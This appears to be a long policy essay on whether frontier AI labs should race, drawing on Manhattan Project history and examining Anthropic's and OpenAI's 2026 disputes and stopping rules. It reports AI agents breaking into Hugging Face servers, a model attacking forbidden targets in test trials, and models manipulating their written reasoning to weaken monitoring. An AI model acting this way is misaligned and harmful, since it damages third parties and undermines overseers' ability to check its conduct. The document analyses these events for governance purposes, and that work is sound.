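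AI may still confer more power than the early atomic bombs did, because a developer can copy a finished model onto more computers in hours. But anyone who claims that being first would decide the outcome needs to show that the leader could turn new ideas into usable power before its rival caught up, as Amodei's comparison assumes.

### What a leader could do with the time

A lead is valuable only if its owner can use it, and each possible use has its own requirements.

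| Use of the lead | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Spend it on safety | A lead as long as the safety work takes, and other labs close behind that also slow down |
| Set standards | Developers and governments who accept the standards, and a way to check that they comply |
| Build defences | AI that its makers can trust, and defenders who can act before attackers catch up |
| Stop others | The power to find and disable rival projects, and a government willing to risk war |

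In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for using a lead to improve safety. He argued that a healthy lead over China would give the United States "room to maneuver", because it could use up some of that lead on extra alignment work at the most dangerous stage. The idea makes sense for a country with one AI project but is harder to apply in a country with several competing labs.

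Suppose the leading American lab is one month ahead of the next American lab and six months ahead of the best Chinese one. If it stops for more than a month to work on safety, its American rival overtakes it, so on its own it can use only one month of the country's six-month lead. To use the rest, the American labs would have to agree to slow down together, or the government would have to make them. So a lab that defends its speed by saying that the lead will give it time for safety work should be pushing for an agreement or a law that would let the labs use that time.

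Standards are easier to set when other developers gain something by accepting them. After a dispute with the government in June 2026, Anthropic said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of "jailbreaks" (methods of getting round a model's safeguards). A leading lab has some influence over such rules, but so do several companies that are not in first place. None of the companies in this group feared being conquered by another.

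Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies is meant to give other countries a reason to accept common rules. Members would share chips and defend one another, and other countries could join later if they met the standards. He hopes the whole world will eventually join. This improves on the Baruch Plan in one respect, since a country that joined would get chips and protection at once. But China, like the Soviet Union under that plan, would have to accept the leader's rules while it was behind. If it refused, it could rely on its own developers, as the Soviet Union relied on its own physicists.

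### The argument from defence

Pachocki makes the most careful case that the world needs more powerful models soon. The best reason he finds for moving fast is that people will need AI systems to protect them "against the dangers posed by other AI". Models are becoming better than people at breaking into computer systems, and he thinks there is only a short time to use the best models to secure critical infrastructure. He expects people will later need powerful AI to stop rogue agents as they act and to invent new kinds of protection.

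The argument for being first is strongest in computer security. If a careful lab's model finds a flaw in a bank's software first, the bank can repair it before a criminal's model finds it. Anthropic followed this approach earlier in 2026, when it gave a small group of users access to Mythos before releasing Fable, a version with more safeguards, to the public. This approach works less well against engineered diseases, because the human body can't be patched like software and attackers have the advantage.

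Defenders have only the time between when the first careful developer has new tools and when the first attacker has equally good ones. Suppose attackers are eight months behind. If every developer, including those the attackers rely on, moves twice as fast, the attackers may soon be only four months behind. If they stay eight months behind, twice as many new dangers will arrive during that time. Either way, moving faster doesn't give defenders more time for each repair. They would gain more from keeping advanced models out of attackers' hands and installing repairs faster.

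The argument also depends on the defensive AI being trustworthy, which Pachocki acknowledges is uncertain. OpenAI's main method of checking its models is to read the reasoning they write out before they act. He reports that its ability to rely on this is "progressively diminishing", partly because the models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. If a lab rushed to build a defensive AI it could not check, that AI might itself become a threat.

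Pachocki writes that the need for defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness", and that racing ahead whatever the consequences seems absurd to anyone who has grasped what is at stake. Within those limits, his argument gives careful developers a good reason to stay ahead of attackers, but not of one another. If two careful labs are a month apart, the bank is almost equally safe whichever one finds the flaw.

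### If winning is decisive, rivals may not wait

Stopping others is the most ambitious use of a lead and the one rivals have most reason to fear. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman base their case against racing on that fear. They start from two assumptions usually made by people who want the United States to race: that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both are true, the race is too dangerous to run.

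Suppose Chinese leaders learn that an American project is six months from a system that could disarm them. If they wait, they will be permanently at the mercy of the United States. If they sabotage the project, they risk a war, but they may prefer that risk. American leaders would face the same choice if China were ahead. A country that races to win a decisive advantage therefore gives its rival a motive to attack before it has one.

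The race also makes loss of control more likely, because both sides have less time for safety work and more reason to keep secrets from people who might spot a mistake. *The Manhattan Trap* describes a third danger, to democracy at home. Whoever controlled a system powerful enough to defeat any foreign rival might also be able to overpower domestic opponents. A citizen who fears a Chinese dictator with superintelligence therefore has reason to ask who would control an American superintelligence.

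If winning would not be decisive, the danger of attack is smaller, but so is the reason to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion in *Against racing to AGI*, and they develop it with Matthew Rendall in the "Triple Risk" paper of October 2026. The "Triple Risk" paper warns that the United States could lose the race, that the race could start a war, and that everybody could lose control to the machines. Because the two papers share two authors, they don't count as independent support.

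Rendall and his colleagues are less sure about the war than about the loss of control. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and so see no reason to attack. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a rival's programme, and bombing its datacentres would mean attacking a country with nuclear weapons. The United States did not strike the Soviet nuclear programme even when the Soviet Union had no bomb to strike back with, which supports some of this caution. Still, Rendall and his colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and that many of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, where a crisis could start for other reasons.

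These doubts mean the trap has an exception, because a country could win safely if AI really was decisive and its rival did not realise this until too late. That would be a lot to rely on, and American leaders have made it less likely that China would realise too late by announcing the stakes where Chinese officials can read them. Trump has proclaimed, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Bessent has spoken about China in similar terms.

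### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that the threat of sabotage could create stability, because no state would try to gain sole control of superintelligence if it expected its rivals to disable the project. They called this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Rivals might begin by spying, then launch covert cyberattacks on a training run, and finally bomb the datacentres.

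The proposal has one clear merit, which is that a government has more reason to negotiate if it knows it will not be allowed to win the race. The proposal also includes measures to keep sabotage from turning into war, such as agreeing in advance on what would provoke sabotage and building datacentres far from cities.

Nuclear deterrence works after both sides have the weapon, but this kind of deterrence has to work before either does. Each government would have to judge how close its rival was and when to act. The United States discovered the Soviet test of 1949 when its aircraft collected radioactive dust days after the explosion, too late to prevent it. A datacentre where AI has begun to improve itself would produce no fallout to detect, and it may look much like one that is serving customers. A government that acted too early could start a war over an ordinary commercial model, and one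 that waited for certainty might act too late.

If a frontier lab tells the world that its next system will give one country mastery over the others, and foreign governments believe it, the lab's buildings become military targets and those governments have reason to recruit or threaten its staff. Directors who expect their lab's system to be decisive should already have planned for this.

### The case for a national lead

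People who favour an American lead can reasonably reply that a close race is the most dangerous kind, because neither side dares to slow down, and that the remedy is a wider lead. A country with a two-year lead, unlike one with a two-week lead, can stop for six months at the critical point and still be ahead. Aschenbrenner added that the United States could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

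According to Rendall and his colleagues, whether being first would decide the outcome depends on several things going well. China would have to refrain from attacking while the United States built superintelligence. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting its rules, or disarm it without unbearable losses. The American government would also have to want to use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

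The failure of the Baruch Plan is further evidence against the hope of negotiating from strength. In 1946 only the United States had the atomic bomb, yet the Soviet Union chose to build its own rather than accept the plan. A lead may persuade a rival to negotiate, as Bessent says it has with China, but the rival may also conclude that it will get better terms once it has caught up.

How a country widens its lead also matters. If it speeds up its own labs to gain time, its rival may speed up in response. Amodei prefers to deny China advanced chips, which could slow the rival without making the leader hurry. That is the best form of the case for a national lead, but the American government has not followed it consistently. Rendall and his colleagues note that it has repeatedly loosened its controls and has allowed the chipmaker Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.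 If the country's survival depends on its lead, it is hard to see how it can safely sell its rival the means to catch up.

### How the bomb's scientists lost their say

The Chicago scientists who worked on plutonium were among the first builders of a decisive technology to learn how little say they would have over it. James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Germany in 1933, joined the project on the understanding that he could give a senior official his views on the bomb's use. In June 1945 he chaired a committee of seven that included Leo Szilard, whose fear of a German bomb had helped start the effort.

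The Franck Report urged the government to demonstrate the bomb on a desert or barren island, before representatives of other countries, instead of dropping it on Japan without warning. The committee argued that with a surprise attack the United States would lose the trust it needed for international control and set off an arms race. It expected other nations to catch up in three or four years, which was almost exactly right, whereas Groves had talked of as long as twenty.

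Franck took the report to Washington, where an assistant to the secretary of war received it. A few days later, four senior scientists who advised the government, including Oppenheimer, considered the question. They replied that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", and added that scientists had no special competence in political and military matters. So the people who had built the bomb disagreed, and the government could choose the advice it preferred.

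Szilard then circulated a petition, and seventy scientists in Chicago signed the version dated 17 July 1945, the day after the first test. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms in full. Szilard sent it through official channels, and Groves held it until 1 August. Truman never saw it, and the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

Companies and allies also had little control over the bomb. DuPont built and ran the reactors that made the plutonium, for its costs and a fee of one dollar, but had no say in how the army used it. Britain had started serious work on the bomb before the United States, and in 1943 the two governments agreed that neither would use it without the other's consent. But in 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which made bomb material a government monopoly and cut Britain off from American research.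 The British had to build their own bomb, which they tested in 1952.

Today's labs are in a stronger position than Szilard was. They own their models, employ the people who understand them and can hire lawyers. In 1945 the army owned the laboratories and could prosecute anyone who talked. But in 2026 the American government twice demonstrated how much power it had over a leading lab.

### Two orders against Anthropic

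On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Amodei that Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were subject to export controls. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the rule covered every foreign country and every foreign person in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), this included the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

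An official told Axios that the government acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken one of the models, and that Anthropic had already refused a government request to pause the release. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness". Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that other companies' models could do the same things without a jailbreak. It repeated that governments should have the power to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent process set out in law, but said this action did not meet that standard.

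The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after eighteen days. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic had promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

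The day before Lutnick's letter, Amodei published an essay calling for an alliance of democracies led by their AI. In Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), Yao Xu and Guo Borui conclude that a company does not escape state control by tying itself to national strategy, and that doing so may do it serious harm. They write from a Chinese university and have little sympathy with Amodei's plans for China, but events support them on this point.

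The other dispute was about how the American military could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In late February the government declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the military to spying or sabotage. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred its contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work.

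A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from performing national security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority added that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

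The judges decided only that the Pentagon may refuse to buy from a company whose terms it dislikes, not that it may take the company's models. Anthropic could also challenge the government in court, which Szilard could not. In August it won a separate case, when a federal judge in California found that a parallel designation under another law had illegally punished the company for criticising the Pentagon. The judge called the government's record of its reasons "slim" in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

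The government also acted as though it needed the technology. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that in May, government lawyers defended the designation while other officials were working out how to use Mythos against cyberattacks. That need gives a leading lab some bargaining power. It also gives the government a reason to want more control, because depending on a supplier that can refuse would be dangerous.

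### Who should control a decisive technology

Torenberg (2026), in *AI’s Oppenheimer Moment*, states that reason most sharply. Writing for the technology venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), he imagines that in 1945 a private company called McBombalds has built the atomic bomb. Truman wants to buy the two bombs it has in stock. The company offers them with a switch that disarms them near any city, but keeps its own arsenal without the switch. Torenberg argues that if AI is what Anthropic believes it is, the United States is already in this position, and anyone who objects to government control has to explain why somebody else deserves the power.

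The thought experiment exposes a weakness in the standard argument. Few people would want Oppenheimer's employer to have more access to the bomb than the elected president, so a company that tells the public its product will decide the fate of nations can't easily treat the terms of use as an ordinary business matter.

Truman has nowhere else to go in the story because McBombalds has the only bombs in the world, but a Pentagon that dislikes Anthropic's terms can buy from another lab. Amodei's comparison with nuclear weapons was also about later systems, whereas the Pentagon dispute was over a model that companies already used in their offices. Torenberg's choice between the company and the government leaves out courts and legislatures, which can limit both. He also assumes that someone will build such weapons anyway when he claims that the only remaining question is whom to trust with them,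 not whether to build them.

Amodei doesn't want a company to have that power either. He writes that AI may soon be too capable to be "fully entrusted to either governments or companies", and he wants checks on both. He cites the East India Company as a business that came to act like a state. His position is sensible, but it counts against a simple version of the standard argument, in which the world is safer because the right lab wins. Nobody could hold the lab to its promises if it kept full control of a decisive system, and those promises would have little effect on how the system was used if the government took control.

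The more decisive AI turns out to be, the less likely any government is to leave it under private control. A lab's good intentions would therefore have the least effect when being first matters most. If AI is less decisive, the lab may keep its independence, but coming second would not be a disaster.

The lab's best answer is that it can shape the system before anyone takes it over. It decides what its model learns to refuse, how honest the model is and how well people can monitor it, whereas physicists could not build values into a bomb. Some of those choices would remain under a new owner. They would matter especially if the main danger were an accident, because a well-aligned system is safer whoever controls it.

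This influence is real, but the appeals court's ruling shows its limits. Anthropic had built restrictions into Claude that more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and the judges counted this in the Pentagon's favour. A government that took over a decisive system could order the lab to remove such restrictions, or give the work to a lab that had never added them. So a director who hears that the company must win because of its values should ask which of those values it could still protect after such an order, and whether it has already told the government which orders it would refuse.

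## Find the stopping rule and see whether it holds

A lab that accepts every step of the standard argument today may have to abandon it next year. Its main rival may drop out, another lab may become more careful than it is, or its own tests may show that the next model is far more dangerous than anyone expected. The reason for building would then be gone, but the staff, the investors and the half-finished model would remain. A lab therefore needs a stopping rule, a condition stated in advance under which it will halt or slow its work.

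The test for joining the race gives one such condition. The lab in the earlier example puts the risk at 20% if a rival wins, expects a 30% chance of winning itself, and lowers the risk from its rivals by one percentage point. If staying in the race adds 2 points to the overall risk through haste, the lab does more good than harm only while the risk from its own system is below about 15.7%, so by its own reasoning it should stop if that risk reaches 16%.

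That limit rises with the risk from rivals. If they became reckless enough to pose a 50% risk, the same calculation would let the lab continue until its own risk reached 45.7%. It could follow its rule and still build a system almost as likely as not to cause a catastrophe. So a lab also needs a ceiling, a level of risk it won't exceed whatever its rivals do.

Announcing a rule costs nothing. Four things show that a lab means it:

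- It wrote down the trigger in advance, in terms that somebody could later find to be true or false.
- Someone who doesn't profit from continuing decides whether the trigger has occurred.
- It has accepted a cost for keeping the rule, such as lost months, lost revenue or a lower place in the race.
- It has actually stopped or slowed when the rule required it.

A lab that has never used its stopping rule may still be acting in good faith, because the condition for stopping may not have arisen. But until the lab has stopped at least once, outsiders have to rely on its word that it would.

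### Whether the bomb would ignite the air

In 1942, Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If he was right, the Manhattan Project had an obvious reason to stop. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* recounts that Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory, thought it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Compton was helping to build the bomb because he feared a Nazi one, yet his condition for stopping did not depend on what Germany might do.

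The physicists could check the worry by calculation, because a fire in the air would spread only if fusing nitrogen nuclei released energy faster than the hot air radiated it away. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller made this comparison in a report known as LA-602. Where they were unsure of a quantity, they chose the value that made ignition more likely. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, though the margin shrank to a factor of about 1.6 at roughly a hundred billion degrees. No bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature, and if one did, they expected another effect to remove more energy. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they also called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental data.

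LA-602 records the physicists' reasoning, but it dates from 1946, a year after the first test, so it was not the basis for going ahead. They had satisfied themselves before the test that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. A Physics Forums user, undefined314, quotes a transcript of a 1991 interview in which Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, recalled that Konopinski had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible".

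The numerical threshold often credited to Compton isn't evidence that the project ever adopted one. In a 1959 magazine article, the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that Compton had told her he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculation came out slightly lower. There are good reasons to doubt this account, since it appeared 14 years after the test, LA-602 gives a ratio of energies and no probability, and Bethe thought there was no probability to estimate. Compton may have offered the number as an illustration, or Buck may have misunderstood him.

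The number is still useful as a yardstick. With today's population, three in a million amounts to 24,000 expected deaths. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% for AI is over 33,000 times as high. A lab can fairly reply that the two figures differ in kind, because nobody has equations for loss of control like the ones the physicists had. But the lack of a calculation is a poor reason to accept a higher risk.

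The bomb's builders judged the danger themselves, in secret, on behalf of everyone who would have died if they were wrong. In their favour, the man who raised the alarm also worked on the answer, and the answer depended on physics that others could check later. A lab's safety case for a new model can seldom be checked that way.

### Rotblat leaves and the others stay

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, had a private stopping rule. He was there to deter Hitler from using an atomic bomb. In an interview reproduced in *Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood, 2009), he said he had doubts early on but stayed because the Germans might still find a shortcut.

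Over dinner in March 1944, General Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then American allies against Germany. Rotblat calls this a "disagreeable shock" in *Rotblat Account*. When he learned late that year that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would fail to build a bomb.

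When Rotblat decided to leave, security officers produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Their chief conceded that the file was worthless, but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was going. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. His colleagues therefore didn't learn that someone who had shared their original reason for building the bomb thought it no longer held, which would have been useful evidence for them.

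According to Rotblat, the other scientists who stayed most often cited scientific curiosity. They wanted to see whether the theory worked, and would join the debate about using the bomb after the test. Some put off their objections until peace because they hoped a quick end to the war with Japan would save American lives. A few agreed the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

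He published this four decades later and had not been free to discuss his decision at the time, so it is one man's impression. But it fits the dates. Those who waited for the test had only three weeks left before the bombing of Hiroshima, and those who waited for peace missed the decision to use the bomb. None of them had to reject stopping, because they could always postpone it.

An employee of a frontier lab can guard against this by writing down what would make them leave and when they will next check. The lab can help by letting people explain why they left, which Los Alamos did not allow. Anthropic promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) not to impose non-disparagement agreements that would discourage current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns.

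### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October. The committee thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years. Such a bomb could be hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones, its power limited only by the difficulty of delivering it. None of the eight members present supported the all-out effort.

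They objected to this weapon in particular, though they disagreed about how firmly the United States should renounce it. In the same report, they asked the Commission to study ways of producing more bomb material and to work harder on atomic weapons for the battlefield.

Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted the United States to promise unconditionally never to build the hydrogen bomb. They wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide", and that the danger to mankind wholly outweighed any military advantage. They argued that an American programme would not deter the Soviets from trying to build one, and that if the Soviets used it, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. They also thought that by holding back, the United States might set an example that limited war.

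Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi used harsher language, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but proposed a more conditional policy. They wanted the president to tell the world that the programme was wrong and invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop such weapons. They thought the United States could probably detect a rival's test even without inspectors. That made the pledge practical, because the committee believed that nobody could be sure a design would work without exploding it.

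Truman rejected the advice on 31 January 1950, at a meeting that lasted about seven minutes. He asked three senior advisers whether the Russians could build the weapon. They said yes, and he replied that in that case the United States had no choice. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952. The Soviet Union exploded a less powerful bomb that used some fusion in August 1953, and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955. In 1954 the government took away Oppenheimer's security clearance after hearings in which his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was one of the charges. He had dropped that opposition after Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in 1951, which he testified was so "technically sweet" that you had to go ahead with it.

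Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet weapon, later wrote that nothing would have persuaded Stalin to hold back, and that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. If Sakharov was right, setting an example would have failed. The majority was also too optimistic when it doubted that the Soviets would succeed within a decade.

But their main argument for stopping alone was that the United States could survive coming second, because it already had enough atomic bombs to deter an attack. That argument didn't depend on Soviet goodwill. Truman asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, but he also needed to ask what they could do with it that an American atomic arsenal would not prevent. A lab or government that says it can't stop because a rival won't should answer the equivalent question about AI.

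### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains the most generous stopping rule any frontier lab has written. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but it said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

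The promise follows from the standard argument. If the point of competing is to keep careless developers from winning, a lab has no reason to compete with a careful one. Keeping the promise would also reduce haste, because the leader would have one fewer competitor and more time.

OpenAI left itself to judge whether the rival was careful enough and close enough, and named no outsider to decide whether the condition had been met. A company that thinks itself the safest can always find its rivals insufficiently "value-aligned". Keeping the promise would also cost far more now than in 2018, when OpenAI was a non-profit research laboratory. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, its business has been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and its shareholders would lose heavily if it stopped competing.

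OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause, so it is at most a statement of intent. Jakub Pachocki expects that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, so whether the two-year trigger applies is now a practical question. A director could ask the board to state in writing whether it still considers the promise binding, which rivals it has assessed, and what would make one of them qualify.

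### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. In a passage that the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling", delay releasing new models, or do both, if it could build more powerful models before it could protect them.

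The stopping rule always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how it widened. In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to admit the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

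Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic had previously promised to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever others did, which amounts to a ceiling. It now divides its safeguards into those it will adopt regardless and those it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to adopt alone. It kept its existing protections and promised regular risk reports, along with a public list of safety goals that it does not treat as hard commitments.

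Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests were too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the safeguards it might need at higher levels could be impossible for one company to put in place alone, and it cited a report from the research organisation RAND, which called the strictest standard for protecting a model from theft "currently not possible". It added in the policy itself that if a careful developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

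Williams and Freund report another reason. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger a very expensive pause, so the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare it. This is a serious flaw in any rule that lets the builder judge its own case, but the natural remedy is to give the decision to someone else.

Anthropic did retain some promises to delay, in an appendix about competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, which it defines as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

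| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
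| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Competitors are close behind and at least one has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row isn't in Anthropic's appendix, but it follows from the others. It describes the situation assumed in the labs' standard argument for racing, where less careful rivals are close behind. In that situation, the policy does not require Anthropic to wait. The wording also favours continuing when the facts are unclear, since the duty to delay begins only when Anthropic has "clear" or "strong" evidence about its competitors.

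The policy does provide some check on the company's judgement. The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally decide whether the risk is acceptable. But if their case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that rivals pose similar dangers, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. The trust helps choose the company's directors and has no financial stake in the company. Since April it has also been able to request an outside review of the risk reports, according to Anthropic (2026).

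Critics have focused on the broken promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast. Hubinger had once rebuked a critic for doubting that the conditions for pausing were clear. After the revision, thezvi reports, he maintained that he had meant only that the policy stated the lines clearly, not that they would never move. Yet Habryka also called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. He wanted the company to answer for making the promise, because people had trusted it and Anthropic had benefited.

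Williams and Freund raise a more practical objection. They argue that a real pause would have credibly signalled danger and might have pushed governments to act. A report in which a company admits to an unacceptable risk while justifying a release, they say, won't have the same effect. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own policies. On balance they still prefer the revision, because they doubted Anthropic would ever have paused and think it better to be honest about that. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, defended the change by saying that the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be.

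Honesty is a real merit here, and the old policy had done some good. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse, which it put in place in May 2025 at reasonable cost. But the company's reasons support replacing an unworkable limit with a workable one more than they support having no limit. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared, pausing while others rushed ahead, had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before anything had tested it. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but every company has that freedom, and a stopping rule is supposed to limit a company's freedom to continue.

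### OpenAI slows down

OpenAI has the best record of stopping. In July 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face, where they ran their own code on 41 production servers and took full control of at least one machine, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI immediately suspended research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet.

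*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI then halted reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored, and the company reported "great cost and delays" to its research.

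Meanwhile, on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework, the company's counterpart to Anthropic's policy. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. Under Anthropic's appendix, such uncertainty would instead be a reason to continue.

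OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), published four days later, confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release. In a test OpenAI had built based on the Hugging Face break-in, an earlier model running without its usual safeguards tried to attack forbidden targets in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. In September OpenAI released Astra, the most capable model it had broadly deployed.

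OpenAI slowed down without waiting for its rivals and still released a stronger model within weeks. That undermines the claim that competition makes it impossible for a lab to delay alone. It doesn't show that a lab could survive a long delay, because this one lasted weeks, covered only part of the work and ended with OpenAI still at the front.

The pause also shows how much discretion OpenAI kept. The company decided when to stop, wrote many of the new safety requirements during the pause, and then decided that it had met them. It acted only after its agents had harmed somebody else, and it later admitted that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The pause would have been much more convincing if an outside evaluator could have kept the run on hold.

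One of OpenAI's new procedures is a better model for a stopping rule than the pause itself. If the monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The trigger is specific, and the default is to stop unless someone can show that it is safe to continue. OpenAI could apply the same principle to a whole training run, with a longer deadline and someone from outside the company to judge whether it is safe to continue.

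### A pause that waits for everyone

Two months before OpenAI's announcements, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that once systems existed to verify a slowdown, it would expect to slow down or pause for a while, provided that the other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". It added that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions.

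A lab can consistently believe that everyone should slow down, that slowing alone would do little good, and that it should therefore continue until the others agree. One would expect this position if the race is an assurance problem rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

But the rule never requires a lab to stop alone. Suppose every frontier lab adopted it. They would all keep their promises if they all stopped, but they could also all race right up to a catastrophe without breaking them, because the condition for stopping would never have been met.

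The condition also becomes harder to meet as the number of labs grows, because one developer that sincerely thinks the danger is imaginary can keep all the others racing. If a lab waits for five others, and each has an independent 90% chance of stopping verifiably, the chance that all five stop is 59%. If each has a 70% chance, it falls to 17%.

Anthropic admits that verification would be difficult and that whoever continued in secret could take the lead. It cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites, as evidence that verification can work, but notes that such regimes took decades to build and that "we don't have that long". So by its own account, the condition may well not be met in time. Anthropic therefore needs a second rule for what it will do if verification never arrives, but it doesn't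 give one.

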